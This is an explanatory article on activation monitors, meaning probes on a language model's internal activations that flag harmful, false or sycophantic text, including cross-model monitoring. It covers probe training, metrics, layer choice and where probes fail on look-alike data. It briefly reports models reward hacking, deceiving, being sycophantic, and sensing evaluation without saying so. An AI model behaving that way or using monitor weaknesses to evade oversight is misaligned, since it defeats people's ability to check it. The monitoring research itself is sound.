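# Reading one AI model's activations to flag harmful outputs from another: methods and limits

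## What an activation monitor is and whose activations it reads

An activation monitor is a small classifier that judges whether a text is harmful, false or otherwise unsafe. It uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the text, rather than any answer the model writes about it. A language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The writing model is the AI system whose outputs need checking, and the reading model is the one whose activations go to the classifier. The same model can fill both roles, but if they are different models, the arrangement is a cross-model monitor.

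Monitors of every kind matter more as AI systems act with less supervision. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, defines a system's monitorability as how well people can work out, from its behaviour and any other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as it should. The primer adds that nobody yet understands the limits of many monitoring techniques well. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to use another language model as the monitor, which reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. An activation monitor also runs a language model over the material, but takes the verdict from that model's internal activations.

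### From a sentence to activations

One text a model could read is the sentence "Bob punches Joe.", adapted from an example passage in Tillman and Mossing's *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025). The reading model can be Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of two models that *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) examines. It is an open model with 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers.

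The first step splits the sentence into tokens, which are the words, word pieces and punctuation marks that the model handles as units. For example, the tokens might be "Bob", "punches", "Joe" and the full stop. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of 3,584 numbers. At this stage the vector depends only on the token, so "Joe" gets the same vector whether Joe punches someone or is punched. The vectors then go through the layers one after another. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, and a second step transforms each vector separately and adds the result to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. After some layers, the vector at "Joe" can carry the information that Bob is punching him. Attention in these models never draws on later tokens, so the vector at "Bob" can't carry this information.

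Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, write the same process in three lines:

A₁(X) = E(X)
Aₗ(X) = Bₗ(Aₗ₋₁(X))
f(X) = R(A_L(X))

X is the text as tokens, E is the lookup, and Bₗ is layer (or "block") l. R is the readout, which turns the last layer's vectors into a probability for every possible next token. Each Aₗ is a grid with one row per token and one column per number in the vector. An activation is one row of this grid, the vector the model holds at a given layer for a given token. For the four tokens about Bob and Joe, 28 layers give 4 × 28 × 3,584, or 401,408 numbers, but the model's user receives only the next token.

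### Probes

To a person those numbers mean nothing. A probe is a small classifier that learns, from labelled examples, to turn them into a score, while the model itself stays unchanged. The plainest kind is logistic regression on one activation a:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here w is a list of 3,584 weights, b is a single number, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run harmful and harmless texts through the model, save the activations from one layer, and adjust w and b until p is high for the harmful texts and low for the rest. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a text lies. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, which they chose by testing candidate layers on held-out training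 data. Probes can also be small neural networks. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained one on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It has 12.6 million parameters, only 0.16 percent as many as the model.

The token an activation comes from affects what a monitor can detect. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, before any reply exists, so its probe's input reflects what the model has computed about the request and contains no information about an answer.

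The technique dates back to 2016, when Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes to study what the intermediate layers of a neural network contain. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues reported that concepts relevant to safety appear as directions in a language model's hidden states. They called their approach representation engineering.

### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor gives each text a score, and an operator sets the threshold above which a text is flagged. Every text in a test falls into one of four cells. The counts below are for text inputs to Gemma-3 and come from *SALLIE* (2026), which compares detectors for jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes).

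| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (913 texts) | 701 | 212 |
| Harmless (600 texts) | 36 | 564 |

Recall, the share of harmful texts that the monitor flags, is 76.8 percent (701 of 913). Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 95.1 percent (701 of 737). F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.850, and it is low if either is low. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the monitor flags, is 6.0 percent (36 of 600). Accuracy, the share of all texts classified correctly, is 83.6 percent.

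Precision, and therefore F1, depends on what share of the test texts are harmful. If 1 percent of the texts were harmful instead of 60 percent, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 11 percent.

AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful texts at the strict thresholds an operator may want. McKenzie and colleagues looked for "high-stakes" conversations, ones that might lead to significant harm, and chose a type of probe whose AUROC averaged above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with the false-positive rate held to 1 percent, their best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes cases. The best language model they compared it with caught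 55 percent.

### Why not simply ask the model?

A model that can process a text can also answer questions about it without labelled examples. The argument for using a probe instead is that the model's answer can leave out information its activations contain. Beaglehole and colleagues cite an exchange in which GPT-3.5 was asked how many people work for the BBC and replied that it did not have the exact number, but then gave it in response to indirect questions. Asking can also fail because the model refuses to answer. McKenzie and colleagues found that this often happened when they asked models to classify sensitive texts, so they had to compare the probabilities of two preset answers instead of using a generated reply.

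Probing a model's activations can be much more accurate than asking a model in words. On HaluEval, a collection of correct and invented answers, Beaglehole and colleagues got 60.0 percent accuracy by asking Llama-3.1-8B and 65.2 percent by asking the much stronger GPT-4o. A logistic probe on the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B reached 92.8 percent.

That comparison somewhat favours the probe, which had about 12,000 labelled examples from the same dataset while the judges had none. The probe could therefore also learn whatever patterns distinguish HaluEval's invented answers from its correct ones. On another hallucination benchmark, FAVA, the probe led the same model asked in words by only 3.5 points (57.8 percent to 54.3), and GPT-4o beat both with 66.9. Tillman and Mossing, who compared the methods on an OpenAI model, found that asking in words is a reasonable baseline when there is computing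 power to spare, but that probes can beat it substantially given enough training data. A probe's advantage therefore comes partly from information in the activations and partly from supervised learning, and a comparison with an untrained judge cannot separate the two.

### Three arrangements

A developer who wants to check a model's outputs can put the check in three places.

| Arrangement | Access it needs | Cost in outline | What it could detect |
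|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model or prompted judge | The text | A run of a second language model | What a reader can infer from the text and state as a verdict |
| Own-activation monitor | The writing model's activations | Very little beyond the writing itself | The content, and also states of the writing model that leave no trace in the text |
| Cross-model monitor | The text, and an open model to read it | A run of the reading model | What the reading model's activations register about the text |

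A guard model, such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard, is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model asked in ordinary language to make the same judgment. Both work on any system whose text is available, but Khatri and colleagues object that they have access only to the inputs and outputs, which an attacker also works with, and not to what happens in between.

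Most deployed activation monitors read the activations of the same model that writes the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that reuse activations the model already computes while producing its reply, so they add very little computation. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), a hallucination detector that also reads the writing model, needs access to its hidden states and so does not directly apply to closed services that return only text or token probabilities. In practice, only the company that runs a closed model can build this kind of monitor for it.

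A cross-model monitor is a compromise because it reads activations, but not those of the model that wrote the output. In Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, a small open model receives a source document, a question and a finished answer, and a classifier uses the small model's internals to decide whether the answer departs from the source. Unlike a probe on a single vector, the classifier uses eighteen kinds of measurement, including how strongly each part of the attention mechanism draws on the source document and the score of a separate hallucination detector. On answers written by GPT-4, whose activations are closed to outsiders, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.849 with either Gemma-2-9B or Qwen2.5-7B as the small model.

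The most obvious reason to read with a different model is that the writing model is closed. Singh and colleagues add that a company using several models would otherwise need a separate monitor for each, and that rerunning a very large writing model just to check its answer doubles the computing bill.

When a reply is checked after the event, its activations are usually gone. A 1,000-token reply from Qwen2.5-7B involves about 100 million activation numbers, which take up some 200 megabytes at two bytes each, while the text fits in a few kilobytes. An investigator who has only the transcript has to run it through a model again. The model that wrote the reply works well for this, if it is available. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) replayed the exact prompt and answer through the model that had produced them, and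 their monitors worked almost as well as on the live activations. If the original model is unavailable, a different model has to process the transcript.

### Self-monitoring papers that test on other people's text

Many papers present their method as a model monitoring itself but test it on stored text that the model did not write. McKenzie and colleagues assume that Llama-3.3-70B is already generating replies, so obtaining its activations takes no extra computation. But they trained their probes on conversations generated by GPT-4o, and their test sets include medical dialogues and prompts that people wrote to provoke bad behaviour. Khatri and colleagues ask whether a model "already knows" that content is harmful. One of their tests uses BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers released in 2023, a year before Llama-3.1-8B. Their F1 score on that test was 82.7 percent, close to the guard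 model WildGuard's 84.4 percent, but it measures how well Llama's activations can be used to detect harm in text that Llama did not write.

In the terms used here, these are cross-model results, so they are stronger evidence for reading with a different model than the researchers set out to provide, but weaker evidence that a model's activations reveal its own misconduct. The distinction matters for replies but hardly matters for user prompts, which a deployed model only reads anyway. Tillman and Mossing ran both kinds of test. They took the passages on violence and harassment from a stored collection, but for factual questions they sampled answers from the same version of ChatGPT whose activations they probed.

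### Harmful content and hidden intent

Whether the choice of reading model matters depends on what the monitor is looking for. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever wrote them and for whatever reason, so a competent reading model can detect the harm from the text alone. False statements are less clear-cut. Singh and colleagues treat a hallucination as a mismatch between an answer and its source, which any reading model can detect if it also has the source. Without the source, the reading model must have learned the relevant facts itself.

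Intent and deception may not show in the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into English in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They interpret some of the translations as showing that the model believed it was being evaluated when its output didn't mention this. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating) and uses probes to detect it.

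Activations can hold information that the text lacks, and the cleanest demonstration of this is artificial. Oldfield and colleagues either added a fixed random vector to the residual stream of Qwen3-14B or subtracted it, choosing at random, and successfully trained monitors to tell which. Nothing in the transcript depended on that choice, so a cross-model monitor could only have guessed.

Their more realistic experiment tested for sycophancy. A model judged whether the narrator of an online anecdote was in the wrong, after a hint about which answer the user preferred. The monitor had to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. A single transcript does not settle this, because a model that agrees with the user may already have held that view. Four models that were asked the question directly scored AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.80, while monitors trained on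 the activations of the original run scored 0.96 to 0.98. These monitors were fine-tuned adapters, which are more powerful than an ordinary probe, and they kept most of their advantage when the activations came instead from the same model processing an altered copy of the transcript.

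## From a transcript to a harm score: the basic procedure

A cross-model monitor takes a user's prompt and another system's reply and produces a single harm score. It puts both texts into the reading model's format, runs that model over them once, takes a vector of activations from one layer and applies a probe to it. Each step is simple, but most leave room for mistakes that improve the monitor's test results while making it worse in use.

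### Assembling and formatting the text

What a probe detects depends first on what its training labels describe, and a harmful request can get a harmless reply. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two logistic probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, one with labels for whether the request was harmful and the other with labels for whether the model's reply turned out to be unsafe. When a user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused, the first probe gave 0.998 and the second gave 0.069, and both were correct. The second probe predicts a reply that does not exist yet, which makes sense only for the model that is about to write it. A monitor for finished replies needs the reply in its input and labels that describe the reply.

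The input should include the prompt as well as the reply, because whether a reply is harmful can depend on the request. "About two teaspoons" is harmless if the question was about baking powder but may be harmful if it was about poison. Attention carries information forward from the prompt, so the activations at the reply's tokens reflect the request even if the probe uses only those activations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, rely on this to detect sycophancy with Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe uses activations from the reply alone, even though a reply that places Bishkek in Germany is sycophantic only because the user has just claimed the same.

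Information carried this way can also reveal the label. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio used system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) that described the assistant as honest or as deceptive, followed by identical text. They excluded the system prompt's tokens from the probe's input because those tokens state the label. But the activations for the identical text differ only because of the system prompt, so the probe may have learned to detect an instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. Four of their five probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.95 on a test set built in a similar way, but the best probe reached 0.706 on another where the assistant's answer was itself honest or deceptive.

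Chat models learn from conversations formatted with a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A transcript from another system can go into the template as if the reading model had taken part in the conversation, or it can be quoted in a single user message with plain labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:". Tillman and Mossing use the first layout for ordinary probes on conversations and the second when they add a question about the text. A probe trained on one layout may not work on the other.

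Template tokens can distort an average. In Bajwa and Poesio's data on high-stakes requests, these tokens made up 53 percent of a training text's tokens and were the same in every text, so the researchers excluded them. Li and colleagues had a worse problem in their first round of data. The wrappers around the requests contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, so a probe could score well by detecting the numbers. The team fixed the numbering and trained new probes for later experiments.

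Another common shortcut is to cut texts to a fixed length. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) keeps only the first 64 tokens of each request, after confirming that every request in the main test set fits within that limit. A full reply would not fit, and the harmful part could come after the cut.

### The forward pass and the choice of layer

Because the reply already exists, the reading model can process all its tokens at once and doesn't have to generate any, so the pass takes fairly little compute. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* ran its 7-billion-parameter model, compressed to four bits per weight, on a single T4 graphics card. To process several texts at once, software pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens. This padding has to go on the left if the code takes the vector at the last position. If it goes on the right, the program scores the shorter texts from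 a dummy token's vector without raising an error.

To choose a layer, researchers usually train a small probe on each candidate and compare them on held-out parts of the training data. *TRACE* (2026) does this with equal numbers of harmful and safe responses from the WildGuard training set (3,084 to 3,970 of each, depending on the model), using the activation at the last token of each response. It splits the data into five parts, tests each part with a probe trained on the other four, and keeps the layer with the highest average accuracy.

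The best layer is usually in the middle or later part of the model, but there is no fixed rule. Tillman and Mossing found that a layer about 75 percent of the way through was roughly optimal in a version of GPT-4o. In the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Bajwa and Poesio's procedure selected layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes requests, and they suggest that more complex properties take more layers to compute. Choosing a nearby layer instead of the best one often makes little difference. When Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested linear probes for harmful prompts on Llama-3.1-8B in *Beyond Linear Probes*, the F1 score stayed between 83.2 and 85.2 from layer 10 to layer 24.

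Choosing the layer on easy data can be a bigger mistake. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, the best of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers was the 13th when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and the 23rd when they resembled the harmful ones. On Aya-Expanse-8B, the best layers were the 3rd and the 20th, respectively. An early layer may be enough to separate two vocabularies, and a developer who tests only on easy data would then choose a layer that has not yet computed the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. Combining several layers avoids having to choose one, but requires a larger classifier.

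Layer numbers can also be off by one. In the widely used Hugging Face library, entry 0 of the stored activations holds the token embeddings, so entry 20 is the output of the twentieth block, which is block 19 when counting from zero.

### One vector per text

The chosen layer produces a vector for every token, but the probe takes a single vector for the whole text. The simplest ways to get one are to use the last token's vector or to average the vectors of all the tokens.

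Attention can gather relevant information from the whole text into the last token's activations. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) argues that averaging dilutes this information by mixing in tokens with other grammatical roles. Tillman and Mossing also found that averaging worked substantially worse than using the last token. They got no benefit from taking the maximum of each activation dimension across all tokens either, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the last token worked better than the maximum.

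Bajwa and Poesio found that averaging over tokens worked better on one task and using only the last token worked better on another. On high-stakes conversations, the averaged logistic probe reached an AUROC of 0.774 and the last-token probes about 0.69. On sycophancy, the last-token probes led, the best at 0.879, and the averaged ones came last. The likely reason is that their sycophantic and candid replies follow the same template and differ mostly in the final word, while the evidence that a situation is high-stakes is spread over the whole conversation. The best rule therefore depends on where the evidence is in the text. In a harmful reply it may be anywhere, which makes the choice difficult, especially for longer texts. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, found that last-token probes missed many harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak, while taking the highest score over all tokens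 flagged every harmless prompt in the test.

For a linear probe, scoring the average of the token vectors gives the same result as scoring each vector and averaging the scores, because w · mean(a) + b = mean(w · a + b). An averaged linear probe can therefore provide a score for every token with negligible extra computation, and a reviewer can use the token scores to find the passage that raised the overall score. The two results can differ if the maximum is used instead of the average, or if the probe is a neural network.

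### Standardising the activations

Activation numbers come in very different sizes. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much a typical number varies among texts with the same label. The variance was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Standardising removes the difference. For each position j in the vector, the software computes the mean mⱼ and the standard deviation sⱼ over the training texts and replaces aⱼ with

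zⱼ = (aⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

Standardisation matters because the classifier penalises large weights. Suppose a typical change in one number should move the score by 1. In Llama a typical change is about 0.1, so the weight has to be 10. In Gemma it is about 70, so the weight has to be only 0.014. The penalty grows with the square of the weight, which is 100 in Llama and 0.0002 in Gemma, so the same penalty setting would be about half a million times as strict for Llama as for Gemma. Similar differences arise between the layers of a single model. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* reports that without standardisation the penalty behaved erratically from layer to layer.

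The means and deviations must come from the training texts and stay fixed afterwards. Recomputing them on the test texts would pass information about the test set to the probe, and a monitor that receives one reply at a time has no set of texts to recompute them from. An alternative is to divide each vector by its length, which keeps only its direction. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, normalising both the activation and the probe's direction this way added 1.3 to 1.8 points of F1.

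### The logistic-regression probe

The logistic probe from the previous section now takes the standardised vector z, with weights w and a bias b:

s = w · z + b
p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Take a reading model with vectors of only three numbers. The probe has weights (1.2, −0.8, 0.5) and a bias of −0.4, and the pooled activation for a reply is (0.9, 0.2, 0.6). Then

s = 1.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.82

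and p = 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5 the monitor flags the reply.

Training looks for the weights that minimise a loss over n labelled texts, where yᵢ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one:

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

The first part is the cross-entropy. If the toy reply is harmful, it contributes −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If it is harmless, it contributes −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, so confident errors add the most to the loss. Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, which for one text is (p − y)z plus λw. Suppose the toy reply is harmless, the step size is 0.5 and the penalty is negligible. After one step, the weights become (0.89, −0.87, 0.29), the bias becomes −0.75, and the probability for the same reply falls from 0.69 to 0.51. Repeating this over all texts leads to the weights that minimize the loss, because every local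 minimum of the loss is also a global one.

The second part, λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, is the regularisation. Probes need it because they usually have more weights than training texts. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, for example, used 450 prompts and vectors of 3,584 numbers. A linear probe can then almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even shuffled ones. Once it separates the two classes, larger weights keep lowering the cross-entropy, so without a penalty they would grow without limit. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, a related linear classifier lost up to 27 points of F1 without regularisation when training data were scarce.

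Many papers report the strength of the penalty as C, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. In the scikit-learn software, λ = 1/(nC). Tillman and Mossing settled on C = 0.001 for raw activations, and *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* used 0.05. These values do not carry over between studies because they depend on the number of texts and the scaling. Oldfield and colleagues tried six values between 0.001 and 100 and kept the one that did best on validation data.

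The mean-difference probe is an alternative that needs no training loop. It subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and uses the result as w. It ignores how widely activations vary within each class, so a number that fluctuates for unrelated reasons can dominate the score. In Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes test, with activations averaged over tokens, it reached an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression. On sycophancy, however, their best detector was a mean-difference probe.

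### Asking a question before recording the activations

In prompted probing, the monitor appends a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to the transcript, because otherwise the reading model's input wouldn't specify what to look for. The monitor records the activation at the end of the question, where the model is about to answer, and uses a probe's output on that activation instead of the model's answer.

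Tillman and Mossing compared this with ordinary probes on GPT-4o, using 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for violence and harassment. The passages mix lone prompts with whole conversations, so the results do not separate prompts from responses. They also tested whether the probes could tell the model's correct answers to factual questions from its wrong ones, and positive film reviews from negative ones. The question improved last-token probes on all of these tasks, especially when there were few labelled examples.

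They also tested probes built on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions. Single entries are meant to correspond to recognisable concepts more often than single activation numbers do. The autoencoder for GPT-4o had a dictionary of 512,000 entries, of which 64 were active for a typical token, and was trained on activations from about 144 billion tokens. To classify a passage, the researchers took each entry's highest value over all tokens, kept the 1,000 entries that differed most between the two classes, and applied logistic regression. For harassment, a probe using only ten entries was competitive when trained on all the data.

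The sparse-autoencoder probes did about as well as prompted probing when labelled data was plentiful, and mostly did worse when it was scarce. They also generalised less reliably. Tillman and Mossing tested generalisation in two ways, each for both violence and harassment. They trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and they trained probes on one passage format (multi-turn conversations or isolated texts) and tested them on the other. In two of these four tests, the sparse-autoencoder probes did worse on the new kind of text than ordinary last-token probes that had scored the same on the familiar kind. Prompted probing matched or beat the ordinary probes in all four. Combining sparse-autoencoder probes with prompted probing brought no substantial gain.

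Adding a question requires extra computation for a monitor that uses the writing model's own activations, because in Tillman and Mossing's set-up the model has to process the reformatted conversation again. A cross-model monitor has to process the conversation anyway, so the question adds only its own tokens. Putting the question after the text saves computation when checking for several kinds of harm, because one pass over the conversation serves every question. Checking a 1,000-token conversation for ten kinds of harm, with a 30-token question for each, takes 1,300 tokens this way, compared with 10,300 if each question comes first and the conversation has to be processed ten times. Questions at the end worked almost as well as questions on both sides.

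*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tests whether adding text that names the harm makes the relevant information easier to read from a model's activations. The study used three open models and 13 collections of prompts, each time training probes on 12 collections and testing them on the one left out. The probes classify users' inputs, not responses. The table shows the change in AUROC, in points, compared with adding no text, averaged over the nine collections that contain malicious prompts.

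| Text added after the user's message | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| A request to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify the input by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify it as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Meaningless labels worked about as well as meaningful ones, so most of the gain seems to come from asking the model to classify. But naming the real classes helped at a strict false-positive rate of 1 percent. Little changed on Qwen, whose probe already scored close to its maximum. The length question lowered the score on Llama and raised it on Gemma, so the wording needs testing for each reading model. David and Fomin also avoid most of the extra computation when a writing model monitors itself. They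 attach the question to the computation the model has already stored, record the activation, and discard the question before the reply begins.

Tillman and Mossing did not systematically compare their probes with a fine-tuned guard model, but they report that, anecdotally, a much smaller one matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on the moderation tasks. They also point out that if training had given a model an incentive to deceive its monitors, asking it about its own output might trigger the deception. A probe that adds no text cannot trigger deception in this way.

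### Polynomial probes

A linear probe adds up the contributions of single activation numbers. It can't express that two numbers indicate harm only when both are high. Oldfield and colleagues extend it with products of numbers:

s = b + w · z + Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ + …

The next term has products of three numbers, and so on up to five. Giving every product its own weight is impractical, because Gemma-3-27B's vectors have 5,376 numbers, and the pairs would need 29 million weights and the triples 155 billion. The researchers therefore restrict the term of degree k to a sum of 64 powers, λᵣ(uᵣ · z)ᵏ, each with its own direction uᵣ. The whole five-degree classifier then has 1.38 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

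A truncated polynomial classifier is trained one degree at a time. The linear probe is trained first and its weights are frozen, then each further degree is trained only to correct the sum of the terms before it. This is why the classifier still works if it stops early. An operator can fix the number of terms in advance or let it vary with the text. If it varies, the monitor stops as soon as the probability leaves a band of uncertainty, such as 0.2 to 0.8. The toy reply above has p = 0.69, which is inside the band, so the monitor computes the second term. If that term has the single direction (1, 0, 1) and λ = 0.4, it adds 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.6)² = 0.90. The sum rises to 1.72 and the probability to 0.85, so the monitor stops.

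Oldfield and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of 86,800 training and 1,700 test texts with many adversarial prompts. They classified prompts only and averaged the activations over all tokens. These are the F1 scores on the test set:

| Probe | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Pairwise products only | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
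| Neural network | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial, five degrees | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beats the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points, and on Llama the simpler probe with pairwise products does slightly better than the polynomial. For most prompts, then, the higher-order terms add little to the linear term. The gains are larger for a few kinds of harm. On Gemma, accuracy rises by almost ten points for prompts about individuals' private information and for prompts involving social stereotypes. With early stopping, the classifier often matches the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

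On a different layer of Gemma, the linear probe scored 86.9 and the polynomial probe 88.5, compared with 86.6 for GPT-4o-mini as a prompted judge and 76.9 for the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B. Unlike the other two, the probes were trained on tens of thousands of labelled prompts from the same collection. GPT-4o-mini is also old and small, so these scores are weak evidence of how probes compare with current models.

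### A neural network on the last layer

Khatri and colleagues replace the linear probe with a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network in which each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights and then applies a fixed non-linear function. Their six-layer network reduces the 4,096 numbers at the last token of Llama-3.1-8B's final layer to two outputs, harmful and harmless. They report results on three datasets.

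| Dataset | Text classified | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of guard models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Prompts | 99.7 | 98.5 | 99.1 | No comparison |
| BeaverTails | Responses | 84.1 | 81.4 | 82.7 | WildGuard 84.4, MD-Judge 86.7 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | Prompts | 85.8 | 81.4 | 83.5 | WildGuard 81.9, Llama Guard 3 77.3 |

The guard models' scores come from other papers, so details of the test may differ. BeaverTails is the row that matters for monitoring outputs. On it, the probe scores below both guard models in the table, which have more than 500 times its parameters. It is seven points below the best one listed, BeaverDam, which scores 89.9. The paper describes its procedure only for prompts and does not explain how the question and answer were combined as input to the model, so this result is hard to reproduce exactly.

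Khatri and colleagues conclude that safety information is linearly separable in the activations, meaning that a linear probe could extract it. Their experiment cannot show this because they trained no linear probe. Their conclusion is plausible given the WildGuardMix results, where a neural network gained at most 1.2 points over a linear probe. Khatri and colleagues also used only the final layer, which is rarely the best layer in the comparisons above, and they name this as a limitation.

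### Why scores differ so much between datasets

The same model, layer, token and network gave 99.1 on one dataset and 82.7 on another, so most of the difference must come from the data. BeaverTails is difficult for other systems too, and GPT-4 scored 86.1 on it. The probe did hardly better on AEGIS 2.0, which consists of prompts here, so even if responses are harder to judge than requests, that probably doesn't fully explain the lower score.

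Khatri and colleagues tested on about 100,000 plain prompts from WildJailbreak and left out its adversarial (jailbreak) prompts because they wanted to classify intent. Plain harmful and harmless requests tend to differ in topic and vocabulary, so a probe can separate them largely by those differences.

Schwarz's experiment on prompts shows how much this can matter. Schwarz trained mean-difference probes on five models with 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard harmful set, and 100 everyday instructions. The probes' AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on other broad data, but fell to 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests that shared a topic and a similar form, such as deploying a piece of malware and analysing it for an authorised investigation. At the threshold carried over from the first data, the probes still detected at least 94 percent of the harmful requests, but they also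 blocked 69 to 99 percent of the harmless ones. Logistic regression and neural networks on the same activations blocked fewer harmless requests but detected only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful ones.

Probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested, so the activations did contain it. The first training set had not required probes to use it, because they could separate AdvBench from everyday instructions by topic. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* fits this account. Its probe for English prompts, trained and tested on look-alike requests, reached an AUROC of 0.997. Matched examples would probably help a developer more than a more elaborate classifier.

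Shortcuts other than topic can also raise a score. In the same paper, prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy data and 0.534 on the look-alikes. When Li and colleagues varied the persona in the conversation, the length of Llama's reply alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.995, so a similar score from a probe on that data would not be evidence that the activations register harm. In their first round of data, the same underlying requests appeared in both the training and test sets, so a probe could score well by memorizing them. They later kept all versions of a request in the same set.

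A useful check is to train a word-count classifier on the same labels. When Li and colleagues tested request probes on an external dataset, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886 and the word-count classifier reached 0.607, so the activations added information beyond word counts. The margin can be narrower. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested prompt probes for four models on OR-Bench, which includes many harmless requests that sound dangerous. The probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, and a text classifier scored 0.640.

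Datasets also differ in what they label harmful. ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, labels a request for bikini wallpapers as harmless, but the non-linear probes that Oldfield and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix flagged it. Some texts are hard to classify under any definition. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that probes for self-harm missed posts with figurative language and raised false alarms on mental-health advocacy and posts opening with a content warning.

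F1 also falls when harmful texts are rare. On ToxicChat, where only about 7 percent of the prompts are toxic, Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe flagged 78.7 percent of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 12.5 percent of the others, giving an F1 of 46. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts, the same rates would give an F1 of about 82.

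## Combining many layers of the reading model

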